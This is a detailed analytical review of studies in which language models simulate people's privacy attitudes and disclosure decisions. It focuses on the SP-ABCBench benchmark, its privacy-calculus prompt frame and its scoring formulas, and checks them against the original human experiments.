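GPT-4o's risk scores also varied less than those of Dutch people, with a standard deviation of 0.29 compared with 0.74. Its lowest score in 10,000 responses was 2.71. If the Dutch scores follow a bell curve, about one person in six scored below that.

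Takahashi and Park compare a standard deviation of 0.82 for simulated benefit scores with 1.93 for human ones. The human figure is probably a misprint, since Brits and Jonker's figures for the three privacy types imply about 1.27 for the whole sample. The simulated scores are still about a third less spread out than that.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did little to increase the variation in scores. Between temperatures of 0.6 and 1.4, the standard deviation of the risk score rose from 0.27 to 0.33, and that of the benefit score stayed at about 0.8. At 1.5, more responses were blank or otherwise invalid.

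Takahashi and Park also tried richer personas. The table compares the basic persona with one that adds income and education and one that adds a privacy type, with types assigned in roughly the Dutch proportions.

| | Dutch survey | Basic persona | With income and education | With assigned privacy type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average benefit score | 3.25 | 3.07 | 2.95 | 3.24 |
| Average risk score | 3.41 | 3.97 | 4.01 | 3.80 |
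| Standard deviation of risk score | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| Fundamentalists | 30% | 40% | 61% | 30% (assigned) |
| App users who see low benefit and high risk | 10% | 0% | 0.1% | 28.5% |

Adding income and education left the spread almost unchanged and made fundamentalists the majority. Assigning a privacy type raised the standard deviation above the human one, but it did so by splitting GPT-4o's one uniform group of simulated people into three uniform groups that were too far apart. Simulated fundamentalists had an average risk score of 4.67 and simulated unconcerned people 1.70, a gap of almost 3 points, compared with 0.8 in the Dutch survey. Within each type, the simulated standard deviations were between 0.18 and 0.34, whereas the human ones were around 0.7.

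A designer who looked only at the overall spread would miss that real privacy fundamentalists disagree with one another about payment apps, and that many see less risk than the average pragmatist does.

### Benefits, risks and using the app

Privacy calculus predicts that people who use an app see more benefit and less risk in it than people who don't. Brits and Jonker found this pattern in the Netherlands, and GPT-4o reproduced it with the basic persona, although the prompt contained no opinions about apps. "High" in the next table means above the median of the same sample.

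| | Dutch users | Dutch non-users | Simulated users | Simulated non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High benefit | 72% | 24% | 100% | 18% |
| High risk | 33% | 59% | 11% | 57% |

The simulated differences go in the right direction but are too large. Every simulated user found the app beneficial, so none resembled the 10% of Dutch users who saw low benefit and high risk but used it anyway, which Brits and Jonker call paradoxical use. When the simulated users were assigned a privacy type, the share of paradoxical users rose to 28.5%, apparently because the type outweighed the information about app use.

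Using separate medians also obscures the model's excess concern. A simulated user with a risk score of 3.9 counts as seeing low risk because the simulated median is 4.0, but would count as seeing high risk by the Dutch median of 3.43. By the Dutch standard, most simulated users would see both high benefit and high risk, a combination for which the calculus makes no clear prediction.

A bigger limitation of this result as evidence of weighing is that GPT-4o never decided whether to use an app. The prompt specified the decision, and the model supplied opinions to match. In privacy calculus, people form the opinions first and base the decision on them. A model that only makes up plausible reasons for a given behaviour would produce the same table. The prompt also asked for "various perspectives on the benefits and risks", which already suggests the two sides of the calculus.

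### Testing whether attitudes predict sharing

Chen and colleagues' study comes closer to testing how models weigh privacy against another value. They chose a conflict in which privacy concern should reduce sharing and the wish to help others should increase it. They couldn't tell from one answer whether a model acts on its stated values, because refusing to share data fits privacy concern but contradicts the wish to help. They therefore looked at how the answers vary together over many runs.

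Each model answered three questionnaires 100 times, without a persona, on scales from 1 to 7. The first was about privacy, the second about helping others, and the third about sharing data. Chen and colleagues put the model's average scores from each questionnaire into the next prompt, so the model saw its own scores for privacy and helpfulness before it answered about sharing.

They analysed the answers with a structural equation model, which is a set of regressions that can include variables nobody measures directly. It works in these steps:

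1. It combines three privacy scores (about data collection, awareness and control) into one underlying variable, privacy concern.
2. It estimates how privacy concern and helpfulness each relate to three outcomes: willingness to sacrifice privacy, acceptance of past surveillance and willingness to accept it in future. For each outcome, sharing = p × privacy concern + h × helpfulness + unexplained variation.
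3. It yields six coefficients, three of each kind. Going by human studies, every p should be negative and every h positive.

The agreement measure, called the Value–Action Alignment Rate, scores only these signs. Dividing a coefficient by its standard error, which expresses how uncertain the estimate is, gives z. The loss for that coefficient is then

loss = −ln Φ(a × z)

where a is +1 or −1, depending on the expected sign, and Φ converts the result into a confidence between 0 and 1 that the sign is right. The final score is the average loss over the coefficients, so lower is better, despite the word "rate".

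Suppose a coefficient should be negative. If the estimate is two standard errors below zero, the confidence that the coefficient is negative is 0.977 and the loss is 0.02. If the estimate is zero, the confidence is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If it is two standard errors above zero, the loss is 3.78. When a model's attitudes and sharing are unrelated, chance moves the estimates in both directions. The loss then averages 1 rather than 0.69, because estimates with the wrong sign raise it more than estimates with the right sign lower it.

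| Model | Privacy concern | Sharing | Score, sharing asked last | Score, sharing asked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 5.84 | 2.86 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 6.08 | 2.90 | 0.11 | 1.09 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6.32 | 3.10 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.26 | 2.83 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Amazon Titan | 5.13 | 2.93 | 0.47 | 1.20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.86 | 3.12 | 0.86 | 2.09 |
| GPT-4o-mini | not listed | not listed | 0.86 | 1.08 |
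| Mistral 7B | 6.22 | 2.49 | 2.27 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 5.46 | 3.81 | 4.91 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4 | 6.43 | 3.69 | no estimate | no estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.72 | 2.71 | no estimate | 1.86 |

With the sharing questions last, all six of GPT-4o's coefficients had the expected sign. Qwen3 was more willing to accept future surveillance in runs where it expressed more privacy concern, the opposite of the expected relationship, and that one coefficient accounts for most of its bad score. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 gave answers that were too uniform or too strongly correlated for the method to work.

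Average scores were a poor guide to these relationships. Mistral and Llama showed similar privacy concern, but their alignment scores differed by a factor of ten. Chen and colleagues label scores from 0.7 to 1.0 "weak alignment", which is generous because unrelated answers would often score in that range.

The good scores also depend on the order of the questions. When the sharing questions came first, followed by privacy and then helpfulness, GPT-4o's score rose to 1.09, and the nine measurable models averaged 1.14, about what unrelated answers would produce. Telling models to treat each statement independently also weakened the relationship between answers. When a high privacy score is already in its context, a model may be keeping its next answers consistent with that score.

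Another difficulty is that the 100 runs all come from one language model. The structural model therefore compares random fluctuations in that model's answers, whereas in a human survey it compares people with different attitudes. A language model could fail this test but still make a worried persona share less than a relaxed one.

A model can also score higher by being more consistent than people. Bauer and Schiffinger's pooled correlation between privacy concern and disclosure on social networks was −0.06. If the true correlation were that weak for data sharing, a sample of 100 people would show the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time.

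### What a frame would have to correct

Some models' answers already show the relationships that privacy calculus predicts. In GPT-4o's answers, app use goes with higher benefits and lower risks, and under favourable conditions concern goes with less sharing. Telling GPT-4o to weigh benefits against risks may add little, especially as these patterns among app users are already neater in its answers than in human data. The instruction could help more with a model like Qwen3, whose stated concern did not relate to sharing as the theory predicts.

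Bounded rationality is harder to assess from these studies. Neither questionnaire study varied the familiarity of a company, the effort of a form or the delay before a harm, so neither can show whether models take shortcuts. Cheng and Wang found high concern alongside high sharing, which looks like the gap that present bias predicts. This pattern could also arise if developers train models both to speak cautiously about privacy and to comply with requests.

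That combination makes excess concern hard to correct. A frame that describes people as willing to go along with familiar, low-effort requests might bring a model's survey answers closer to human ones, but the same frame could make its decisions worse in scenarios where it already shares too much.

Giving every simulated participant the same frame can correct the average without adding variety. If a frame lowered each of GPT-4o's risk scores by 0.56, the average would match the Dutch survey exactly, but the standard deviation would still be 0.29. To widen the spread, the frame has to affect some personas more than others, without turning them into the caricatures that the assigned privacy types produced.

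Cheng and Wang's own correction combines multiple personas with interpretable machine learning, whose workings a researcher can inspect, and a generative adversarial network. In such a network, two models train against each other, one generating artificial examples and the other learning to tell them from real ones. Cheng and Wang report that the resulting synthetic subjects match human privacy preferences more closely across several datasets and contexts. The method has to learn from real people's answers, whereas a researcher can add a frame to a prompt without collecting any.

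## SP-ABCBench: one instruction built from both theories

Designers could look for privacy problems before release by testing a product on simulated people. In *Toward Building Behavioral Testbeds for Security and Privacy*, Asadi, Appiah and colleagues created 128 such personas, which they liken to crash dummies. The comparison holds only if the personas react roughly as people do, which Li and colleagues set out to measure. In February 2026 they released SP-ABCBench, a set of 30 tests built from 15 studies of human subjects. They used it to compare twelve models and four ways of describing a person. They also compared a standard prompt with one that adds a frame drawn from privacy calculus and bounded rationality.

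SP stands for security and privacy, and ABC for attitude, behaviour and coherence, which the tests compare. Each test gives a simulation quality score from 0 to 100, which rises as the simulated participants' pooled answers get closer to the published human result.

### What the tests compare

Four attitude tests compare answers given to standard questionnaires. One of the questionnaires, SA-6, has six statements about online security, such as "I often am interested in articles about security threats". Faklaris, Dabbish and Hong tested it on a panel of 209 people whose age, gender and income resembled those of the US population (*A Self-Report Measure of End-User Security Attitudes (SA-6)*, 2019). People rate each statement from 1 to 5, and their score is the average of the six ratings (Faklaris, Dabbish and Hong, *Do They Accept or Resist Cybersecurity Measures?*, 2022). Li and colleagues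 put the statements to 209 simulated people and compare their average score with the human panel's.

The eleven behaviour tests compare what happens when one detail of a scenario changes. In the coupon service test, one version only describes the service, and in the other the provider adds that a privacy act protects the customer. The test checks whether mentioning the law raises the share of people who sign up, as it did in the human study. If 90% of simulated people sign up either way, the simulation has missed the effect, even if 90% is the right share.

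The fifteen coherence tests check how answers relate to each other or differ between groups, so a model can do well on them even if it gets every average wrong. In the SA-6 panel, people aged 40 and over scored 3.69 on average and younger adults 3.40, so the simulated population should show a similar gap. Another test checks the correlation between SA-6 scores and people's intentions to follow good security habits, which was 0.54 in the human data.

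Fifteen of the benchmark's 30 tests, including 13 of the 15 on coherence, come from two security questionnaires, and none of them involves revealing information. SA-6 supplies one attitude test and eight coherence tests. The other questionnaire, about habits such as updating software and choosing passwords, supplies one attitude test and five coherence tests. A frame about when people go along with requests has no obvious bearing on these tests.

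### Four descriptions of the same person

Li and colleagues drew their simulated participants from US census records, choosing individuals so that sex, age and education matched the original study where it reported them. They then described each person in one of four ways:

- Demographic facts only: for example male, 34, bachelor's degree, $55,000.
- A biography of 120 to 150 words, written by a language model. The 34-year-old becomes Marcus, a warehouse supervisor who coaches his daughter's soccer team.
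- A biography with general privacy attitudes. Marcus values his privacy but rarely thinks about online security from day to day.
- A biography with attitudes fitted to the test. Marcus quickly accepts an app's permissions if the app looks useful.

Averaged over all tests and models, the four descriptions scored almost the same, between 58.66 and 59.50. On attitude tests, however, general privacy attitudes scored highest (71.87) and fitted attitudes lowest (54.46). Answers to a question about whether people shred or burn personal documents show why. With general attitudes, 461 of 759 simulated people gave the top answer, and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder. With fitted attitudes, 754 gave the top answer, and one mentioned not owning a shredder.

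Behaviour tests reversed the order. On a sign-up page, nearly all simulated people with general privacy attitudes entered false details, whether or not the page linked to a privacy policy. With fitted attitudes, all 100 entered false details without the link, but only 21 did with it. Li and colleagues consider this close to the published effect. The comparison is a little unfair because the model that wrote the fitted descriptions was given the scenario in advance and could write about the cue that the test varies.

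Fitted attitudes could also lower scores sharply. In another test, people disclosed more to a casual-looking web quiz than to a professional-looking survey. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 76.14 on this test with demographic facts alone and 1.05 with fitted attitudes, because the description made its simulated people suspicious of the casual page.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Given only demographic facts, the twelve models averaged between 50.36 and 63.63. A score near 60 typically means that a simulation gets the direction of an effect right but misses its size, or that the simulated people are too much alike. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored highest and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 lowest, ten points behind its smaller version, GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5 scored slightly lower with medium reasoning (59.07) than with minimal reasoning (60.02). Li and colleagues suggest that more capable models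 may be too rational to reproduce people's hasty choices.

Model size predicts little about the scores, and the evidence that larger models do worse is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues report that OpenAI's smaller models averaged 60.30 and its larger ones 56.48, but the larger group contains only GPT-4.1 and the two versions of GPT-5. Without GPT-4.1, its average would be 59.55, less than a point below the smaller models. The smaller Gemini model also beat the larger one by five points, but GPT-5 with minimal reasoning ranked above GPT-5 Mini. When personas included a biography, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked third and the smaller Flash-Lite ninth.

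Other models' rankings changed with the persona too. GPT-5 with medium reasoning came last when personas included general privacy attitudes and fourth when they included fitted ones. Gemini 3.0 Flash went from first to eleventh between the same two conditions. A designer who picked a model from the overall ranking couldn't expect it to still do well if they rewrote the personas. All twelve models are now at least a generation old, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest.

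### The frame, sentence by sentence

Li and colleagues' frame has nine sentences and about 160 words. The table paraphrases each sentence and gives its most likely origin.

| | What the sentence tells the model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer as a typical person who weighs "everyday trade-offs" and is neither perfectly rational nor blindly trusting | Both theories |
| 2 | People make quick, intuitive judgments that balance benefit, trust, effort and risk | Both theories |
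| 3 | Going along with a clear, familiar, low-effort request is normal | Expected behaviour |
| 4 | Hesitating or refusing is as natural if the request seems vague, unnecessary or "slightly off" | Expected behaviour |
| 5 | You care about privacy and security, and also about convenience and "social normalcy" | Privacy calculus |
| 6 | Most people go by what "feels reasonable right now" and not by ideals | Bounded rationality |
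| 7 | People sometimes cooperate because it seems safe and routine, and sometimes skip or delay because the benefit is unclear or the moment is wrong | Expected behaviour, with reasons from both theories |
| 8 | Be guided by practicality, mild caution and trust that depends on the situation | Neither: a temperament |
| 9 | Don't assume that taking part is good or that caution means refusal; react as a real person like you would | Neither: a warning against one-sided answers |

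Only the fifth and sixth sentences belong clearly to one theory. The second combines weighing with shortcuts, since it describes a quick, intuitive judgment that balances four considerations. This may be closer to how people experience such decisions than either theory is.

Sentences 3, 4 and 7 take up a third of the text. They describe what people do, and a model could follow them without weighing anything.

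The frame also contains very little about specific errors for a text inspired by bounded rationality. When Fawaz and colleagues use the theory to describe a person, they ask for particular biases, such as optimism or present bias, and for the person's main shortcut. Li and colleagues name no bias in their frame. The phrase "right now" hints at present bias, and the mention of delay fits someone who puts off a form that takes effort today, but they don't tell the model to discount a harm because it lies in the future.

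The fifth and eighth sentences add traits to the persona. They describe every simulated participant as caring about privacy, valuing convenience and being mildly cautious, even one whose biography describes a person who shares everything. The opening request for a "typical" person also makes the participants more alike. GPT-4o's simulated Dutch population already varied far less than the real one, and giving everyone the same temperament seems likely to reduce that variation further.

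Finally, the frame's wording suits some tests better than others. It refers to requests, cooperation and participation, which fits an invitation to a survey or a sign-up page. In an attitude questionnaire, a person rates how far they agree with a statement, so there is no request to go along with. The frame also includes "skip" among the things people do, and "skip" is an option in some of the behaviour tests, where the model can answer a sensitive question, skip it or lie.

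### What changed in the scores

Li and colleagues tried the frame on four models, including the best and the worst of the twelve. Their description of the procedure mentions only GPT-5, but they report results for all four. The average score rose by 2.55 points, from 58.7 to 61.3, about 6% of the gap to a perfect 100. Behaviour scores rose by 3.05 points and coherence scores by 3.36, while attitude scores fell by 1.85.

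The overall figure weights each type by its number of tests:

(4 × −1.85 + 11 × 3.05 + 15 × 3.36) ÷ 30 = (−7.40 + 33.55 + 50.40) ÷ 30 = 2.55

Coherence tests therefore account for about two thirds of the gain, and most of them concern security questionnaires. If the three test types counted equally, the gain would be only 1.52 points. The 3.05 points on behaviour tests are more relevant to disclosure decisions.

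All four models improved overall, but their results on the attitude tests differed by developer. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

| Model | Change, all 30 tests | Change, 4 attitude tests | Change, other 26 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +3.23 | +1.47 | +3.50 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | +2.07 | +1.83 | +2.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +2.76 | −5.71 | +4.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +2.14 | −4.99 | +3.24 |
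| Average | +2.55 | −1.85 | +3.23 |

Li and colleagues report the split without explaining it. The Gemini models may have followed the frame more closely than the OpenAI models. They lost more on attitudes and, on average, gained more on the other 26 tests. This is a guess based on two models from each developer, and GPT-4.1 gained more than Gemini 2.5 Flash on those 26 tests.

The effect also depended on the persona. Each cell of the next table gives the four models' average score, first under the standard prompt and then with the frame.

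| Persona | Attitude | Behaviour | Coherence | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts only | 57.78 → 53.00 | 56.45 → 59.07 | 59.45 → 66.07 | 58.12 → 61.76 |
| Biography | 65.77 → 58.96 | 56.26 → 61.47 | 58.03 → 63.19 | 58.41 → 61.99 |
| General privacy attitudes | 69.70 → 67.59 | 56.45 → 60.89 | 58.90 → 58.12 | 59.44 → 60.40 |
| Attitudes fitted to the test | 50.25 → 56.56 | 61.75 → 61.67 | 59.03 → 61.45 | 58.85 → 60.88 |

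Li and colleagues conclude that the frame helped most where the standard prompt did worst, but the results only partly support this. In the attitude column, fitted attitudes had by far the lowest starting score and were the only ones to improve. Of the other three, however, general privacy attitudes started highest and lost the least. In the coherence column, demographic facts started highest and also gained the most. Among the models, GPT-4.1 started lowest and improved most, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started highest and improved second most. The pattern is too irregular to predict what the frame would do for a new persona or model.

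In the behaviour column, fitted attitudes score about 61.7 with or without the frame, and the frame raises the plain biography to nearly the same score. A simpler reading is that both additions direct the model's attention to the situation, one through the person's history and the other through general remarks about people. Either one seems to be enough. If so, the gain came from attention to cues such as a privacy-policy link, and a designer could prompt for that attention without mentioning either theory.

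For attitude surveys, however, the best combination in the table is general privacy attitudes without the frame. A designer who wants to know both what users will say about a coupon service and whether they will sign up would do better with a separate prompt for each.

### Reading the rationales

The models also explained their answers in writing. Two of the researchers read a sample of these explanations, looked for recurring patterns, and then counted certain words. They say the counts help interpret the scores but don't establish what caused an answer.

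One count comes from a test about peer norms. The simulated person is filling in an online questionnaire that asks whether they have ever shoplifted an item worth less than $20. In the scenario, they have. They can admit it, skip the question or deny it. In some versions, a banner shows the share of earlier participants who admitted it.

The word "benefit" appeared in 13 of 100 rationales under the standard prompt and in 61 with the frame. Li and colleagues interpret this as a shift from applying blanket rules to weighing trade-offs. A simulated person without the frame might skip the question because they guard their privacy, while one with the frame objects that the question is sensitive and offers "no clear benefit to me personally".

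However, "benefit" appears twice in the frame, once in a remark that people hold back when "the benefit isn't obvious", which is nearly the same as the model's phrase. The frame also contains "convenience", another word that Li and colleagues counted. Models tend to reuse the vocabulary of their instructions, so a rise in these words shows that the frame affected the rationale's wording, but not that the model compared a benefit with a risk and chose accordingly. A better test would be to offer $5 for each completed question and see whether the answers change.

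With the frame, refusals to disclose rose from 79 to 90 of 100, even though the frame calls cooperation normal and mentions convenience. This counts against the simplest worry about the frame, that it just makes a model more agreeable. The result fits privacy calculus, because admitting to theft brings the respondent no benefit and carries some risk. The shortcuts in the frame also lead to refusal if the question seems unnecessary or slightly odd to the respondent.

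A simpler explanation is that the frame lists skipping among the things people do, and the scenario offers "skip" as an option. Renaming the option would show how much of the rise depends on this shared wording.

Li and colleagues describe the decisions under the two prompts as similar. Refusals were similar, but the number of people who admitted the theft fell from 21 to 10. This drop doesn't by itself make the simulation better or worse, because the test compares disclosure between versions of the scenario. It would matter to a designer who wanted to know how many people will answer the question.

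Coherence scores may have risen for a similar reason. In one of the best results, GPT-5 with the frame scored 96.71 on a test of how privacy concern, trust, perceived risk and willingness to disclose relate to each other. Its rationale was that a very concerned person sees more risk and is therefore less willing to disclose. The frame names trust and risk side by side, which could have prompted the link. In their abstract, Li and colleagues credit the frame with scores above 95 on some behaviour tests, but this is a coherence test, and they report no score for it without the frame.

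Trade-offs are a weaker explanation for any gain on the 13 coherence tests on security, because the frame doesn't specify how people's security habits should relate to their impulsiveness or income. Any gain there may have come from less extreme answers. When almost every simulated person gives the top rating, the ratings vary too little to correlate with much, and a frame that makes them less extreme leaves room for people to differ.

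### Why attitude scores fell

On the attitude tests, more moderate answers made results worse on average. Li and colleagues give the example of an SA-6 statement that the respondent is "extremely motivated" to take every step that keeps their data and accounts safe. Under the standard prompt, one simulated person with a career in technology agreed completely and chose 5. With the frame, the same simulated person balanced security against convenience and chose 3. Among Gemini 2.5 Flash's 209 simulated people, the word "convenience" appeared in 2 responses without the frame and 75 with it.

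SP-ABCBench's explanation is that people describe themselves in surveys as more careful than they are. The frame made models reason as people act, so the models' answers moved away from what people say about themselves. This gap between what people say and what they do is the privacy paradox, and the explanation is plausible as a general account. It would also explain why behaviour and attitude scores moved in opposite directions.

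The human SA-6 scores support it only weakly. In the panel that Faklaris and colleagues studied, women averaged 3.53 and men 3.77, while people under 40 averaged 3.40 and older people 3.69. The overall average must therefore lie between about 3.53 and 3.69, which is above the midpoint of the scale, so people lean slightly towards the ideal. If the average is 3.6, the hedged answer of 3 is 0.6 too low and the enthusiastic answer of 5 is 1.4 too high, so the frame brought the model closer to people in the example that Li and colleagues chose.

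A single statement may not represent the whole questionnaire, and the frame may have lowered the average too far. If the human average were 3.6, for example, lowering the simulated average from 4.0 to 3.0 would turn an overestimate of 0.4 into an underestimate of 0.6. Some of the loss may also come from reduced variation, because the benchmark measures the gap between averages relative to how much people vary. If the frame's shared temperament makes simulated people more alike, the score can fall even when their average doesn't change.

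SA-6 may be part of the problem. Faklaris and colleagues later extended it to 13 statements because the original cannot record ambivalent or unfavourable views of security measures. A simulated person who finds security worthwhile but inconvenient can only express this on SA-6 by agreeing less. The longer version has separate statements about resistance, so testing the frame on it would show whether the model captures the trade-off but SA-6 cannot record it.

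The persona results fit this account of tempered answers fairly well. Personas with fitted attitudes had pushed nearly everyone to the top of the scale on the question about shredding documents, and the frame raised attitude scores for such personas by 6.31 points. Scores fell by 6.81 points for the plain biographies, which had produced more reasonable answers without the frame. The OpenAI models' small gains on attitudes could have the same cause if their unframed answers were too extreme, but the published averages don't show whether they were.

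### Other explanations for the gain

The frame makes the prompt longer, asks again for a realistic answer, warns against one-sided choices, and presents ideas from two theories. Li and colleagues compared it only with the standard prompt. They did not test a control text of the same length, such as a paragraph that asks for realism and moderation without mentioning benefits, risks or effort. If that paragraph also raised behaviour scores by 3 points, the theories would have contributed nothing to the gain.

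*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) gives another reason to want such a control. It reports that changing one attribute in a prompt can also shift a model's choices on attributes the prompt leaves open. The frame adds at least two attributes to every persona, mild caution and a taste for convenience, and either could affect answers that don't involve weighing risks.

Li and colleagues also never separated the two theories. They present the frame as one example of a wider class of prompts based on privacy research, and name contextual integrity, which judges a disclosure by the norms of its setting, as an alternative. One combined frame was a reasonable start for finding out whether any such text helps, but it can't show whether any effect came from the fifth sentence or the sixth. Flemings and Annavaram later gave each theory its own prompt and found negligible gains, although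 they were predicting individual rather than group results.

They also ran no significance tests. They explain that a model gives nearly the same answers each time at the low temperature they used, so running more simulations could have made any difference significant. This is a fair point, and Wang and colleagues likewise found that simulating more people makes a result more stable but not necessarily correct. However, the argument doesn't apply to GPT-5, which ran at the provider's default temperature because that setting can't be changed.

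It also addresses only one kind of uncertainty. The 30 tests are a sample of all the privacy and security questions that a designer might ask, and the frame may have suited these particular ones. An average gain of 3.05 points on eleven behaviour tests could mean a small improvement on each, or no change on ten and a gain of about 34 points on one. Single scores do move that far. On the casual quiz, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 75 points lower with a different persona. All four models improved, which is somewhat reassuring, but if the frame had no real effect, that would still happen by luck one time in 16 for independent models. These four are not really independent, since they come from two developers and took the same tests.

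Models may also have read about the original experiments during training. This applies under both prompts, so it could explain the gain only if the frame makes a model more likely to recognise the study behind a scenario. That is plausible, because the frame describes ordinary privacy behaviour much as a textbook might. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) uses a design that could test this. It varies whether the prompt names the classic experiment, and whether the task is the familiar one or has invented content with the same structure. For SP-ABCBench, a researcher might replace the coupon service with an unfamiliar product and see whether the frame still helps.

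Li and colleagues acknowledge that most of their source studies are American or at least Western, but the frame still describes what "people" and "most people" do. Since the link between expected benefits and disclosure varies with culture, the same text could help with US census personas but mislead a model simulating users elsewhere. Broader human data is available in principle. *SimBench*, by Hu, Baumann and colleagues, combines 20 datasets from a large global pool of participants, with tasks from moral decisions to economic choices.

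The scenarios also end after one choice. A simulated person signs up for coupons or declines, so nobody goes on to receive the texts, regret the decision or get asked for the same number by a second shop. Some of bounded rationality's most distinctive predictions are about repeated choices, such as accepting one small request after another or putting off protection until it becomes harder. The frame mentions delay, but the tests don't include a later decision.

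## What the SP-ABCBench scores measure, checked against the human experiments

The frame raised scores on the behaviour tests by about 3 points, but a higher behaviour score doesn't necessarily mean that the simulated people became more like real ones. Li and colleagues use a different scoring formula for each type of test. The attitude and coherence formulas measure the distance from a published human value. The behaviour formula, as printed, contains no human value, so a simulation that exaggerates a human effect scores higher than one that reproduces it exactly.

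### From answers to scores

An attitude score depends on Cohen's d. This is the difference between the simulated and human averages, divided by a standard deviation that combines the variation in both groups:

attitude score = 100 × (1 − |d| ÷ 2)

A difference of a quarter of a standard deviation scores 87.5, a full standard deviation scores 50, and two or more score 0.

Because d compares only averages, a simulation in which everybody gives the same answer scores 100 if that answer equals the human average. For example, the risk scores of GPT-4o's simulated Dutch population were too high and too uniform. With samples of equal size, d is about 1 and the score is 50. Lowering every simulated answer by 0.56, the gap between the averages, would raise the score to 100 without making the answers more varied.

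A coherence score measures how far a simulated statistic x is from the published one, x*:

coherence score = 100 × (1 − |x − x*| ÷ tolerance)

For correlations the tolerance is 0.5, so a simulated correlation of 0.30 scores 70 if the published one is 0.45. For differences between groups, such as older and younger people, the score compares t-statistics (the gap between the averages divided by its margin of uncertainty), and the tolerance is 2. A simulated value that is too high lowers the score as much as one that is too low by the same amount. If the published t is 2.5, and simulated people show the right gap but vary half as much as real people, their t doubles to 5 and the score is 0.

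A behaviour score depends on a ratio r. For the coupon service, r is the share of people who sign up when the page mentions a privacy law, divided by the share who sign up when it doesn't. The ratio is meant to be above 1 whenever the simulation matches the direction of the human effect.

- If r is 1 or less: behaviour score = 50 × r
- If r is above 1: behaviour score = 50 + 50 × ln(r) ÷ ln(100)

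Ratios above 100 count as 100. Above 1, each doubling of the ratio adds about 7.5 points and each tenfold increase adds 25.

| Ratio r | Behaviour score |
|---|---|
| 0.8 (wrong direction) | 40 |
| 1 (no effect) | 50 |
| 1.4 | 54 |
| 2 | 58 |
| 5 | 67 |
| 10 | 75 |
| 63 | 95 |
| 100 or more | 100 |

A simulation that ignores the change in the scenario therefore scores 50. The median behaviour score in the benchmark was 51.51, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.15. In half the cases, the change raised the behaviour by at most about 15%, had no effect or lowered it.

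The same score also means something different on each type of test. A score of 50 means a miss by one standard deviation on an attitude test, but no response on a behaviour test. Li and colleagues observe that behaviour tests had the lowest average score, but this is weak evidence of which type of test was hardest for the models.

### Four experiments with people

The original experiments show which ratios a faithful simulation should produce. In the first, from *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013), researchers offered Visa gift cards to 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh for taking a short survey about spending. One card held $10 and was anonymous, while the other held $12 but let the researchers link purchases to the shopper's name.

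Some women received the anonymous card and could swap it for the $12 card, while others received the $12 card and could swap it for the anonymous one. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52.1% (37 of 71) kept it, but only 9.7% (6 of 62) of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 for anonymity. Both groups had the same two options, so people with a settled idea of what anonymity is worth should choose the same card whichever one they start with.

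Women who started with neither card fell in between. Of these, 42.2% chose the anonymous card when it was described first and 26.7% when it was described second, a difference just short of statistical significance. In a fifth group, 95.7% chose a $12 anonymous card over a $10 identified one, so the shoppers evidently understood the offer.

The benchmark divides the share who keep the anonymous card by the share who switch to it, which gives 5.4 for the human data. Its scenario labels the $12 card "Trackable", which could matter because Acquisti and colleagues trained their assistants at the mall to avoid words such as "tracked" and "privacy".

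The second experiment tested how the look of a web page affects disclosure. *Strangers on a Plane* (John, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2011) asked 200 Carnegie Mellon students about 15 sensitive behaviours, such as drug use and reading someone else's email. One version of the page had the university's crest and an official title. Another had a cartoon devil and the title "How BAD Are U???" in red. Students admitted to 28% of the behaviours on the devil page and 17% on the official one. But another 30 students, who only compared the two pages, rated the devil page as much less secure.

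Dividing 28% by 17% gives a ratio of 1.65. John and colleagues report 1.98, which is the average of the ratios for each question. The effect was smaller when they repeated the experiment with 180 students. The admission rate for sensitive behaviours was 33% on the casual page and 26% on the professional one, with no significant difference for tame questions. In another experiment with 769 participants, the rates were 33% and 29%, and the difference disappeared among people who had first done an exercise on spotting fraudulent emails.

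That last result is awkward for a benchmark that adds privacy attitudes to personas, because a biography about someone's privacy habits, or a frame that tells the model "you care about privacy and security", may have the same effect as the exercise on fraudulent emails. A faithful simulation would then show no difference between the pages and score only 50.

The human admission rates include people who had nothing to admit, whereas the model is instructed to assume it did everything the questions on the page cover. This is a good reason to use a ratio, because the share of people with something to admit cancels out if it is the same in both groups. If 40% of students in each group have done something, and 70% of those admit it on one page and 42.5% on the other, the overall rates are 28% and 17%. The ratio is 1.65 whether you count all students or only those with something to admit.

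The third experiment tests whether people disclose more when they believe others have. Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2011), in *The Impact of Relative Standards on the Propensity to Disclose*, told survey respondents what earlier respondents had revealed. Those who learned that others had made sensitive disclosures were more willing to make their own, which the researchers call herding. Press coverage put the increase at 27%, or a ratio of 1.27. The paper also reports that the information changed how uncomfortable people felt about disclosing.

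SP-ABCBench turns this into three versions of its shoplifting question, with a banner saying 25% of earlier participants admitted the theft, a banner saying 75%, or no banner. Its two tests compare the 75% version with each of the others. The two scores share a numerator, so both rise if unusually many simulated people admit the theft under the 75% banner.

The fourth experiment, from *Misplaced Confidences*, is about control. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein asked 134 students ten yes-or-no questions on topics such as stealing, lying and drugs. One group learned that answering a question gave the researchers permission to publish the answer. Another group could tick a box next to each question to allow publication. Both groups could prevent any answer from being published, the first by leaving the question blank, but willingness to disclose was about 36 percentage points higher in the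 group with tick boxes.

In other versions, a single box covered all the answers, and every participant ticked it. All participants who were also asked to release their sex, age and country of birth agreed, although these details make people much easier to identify.

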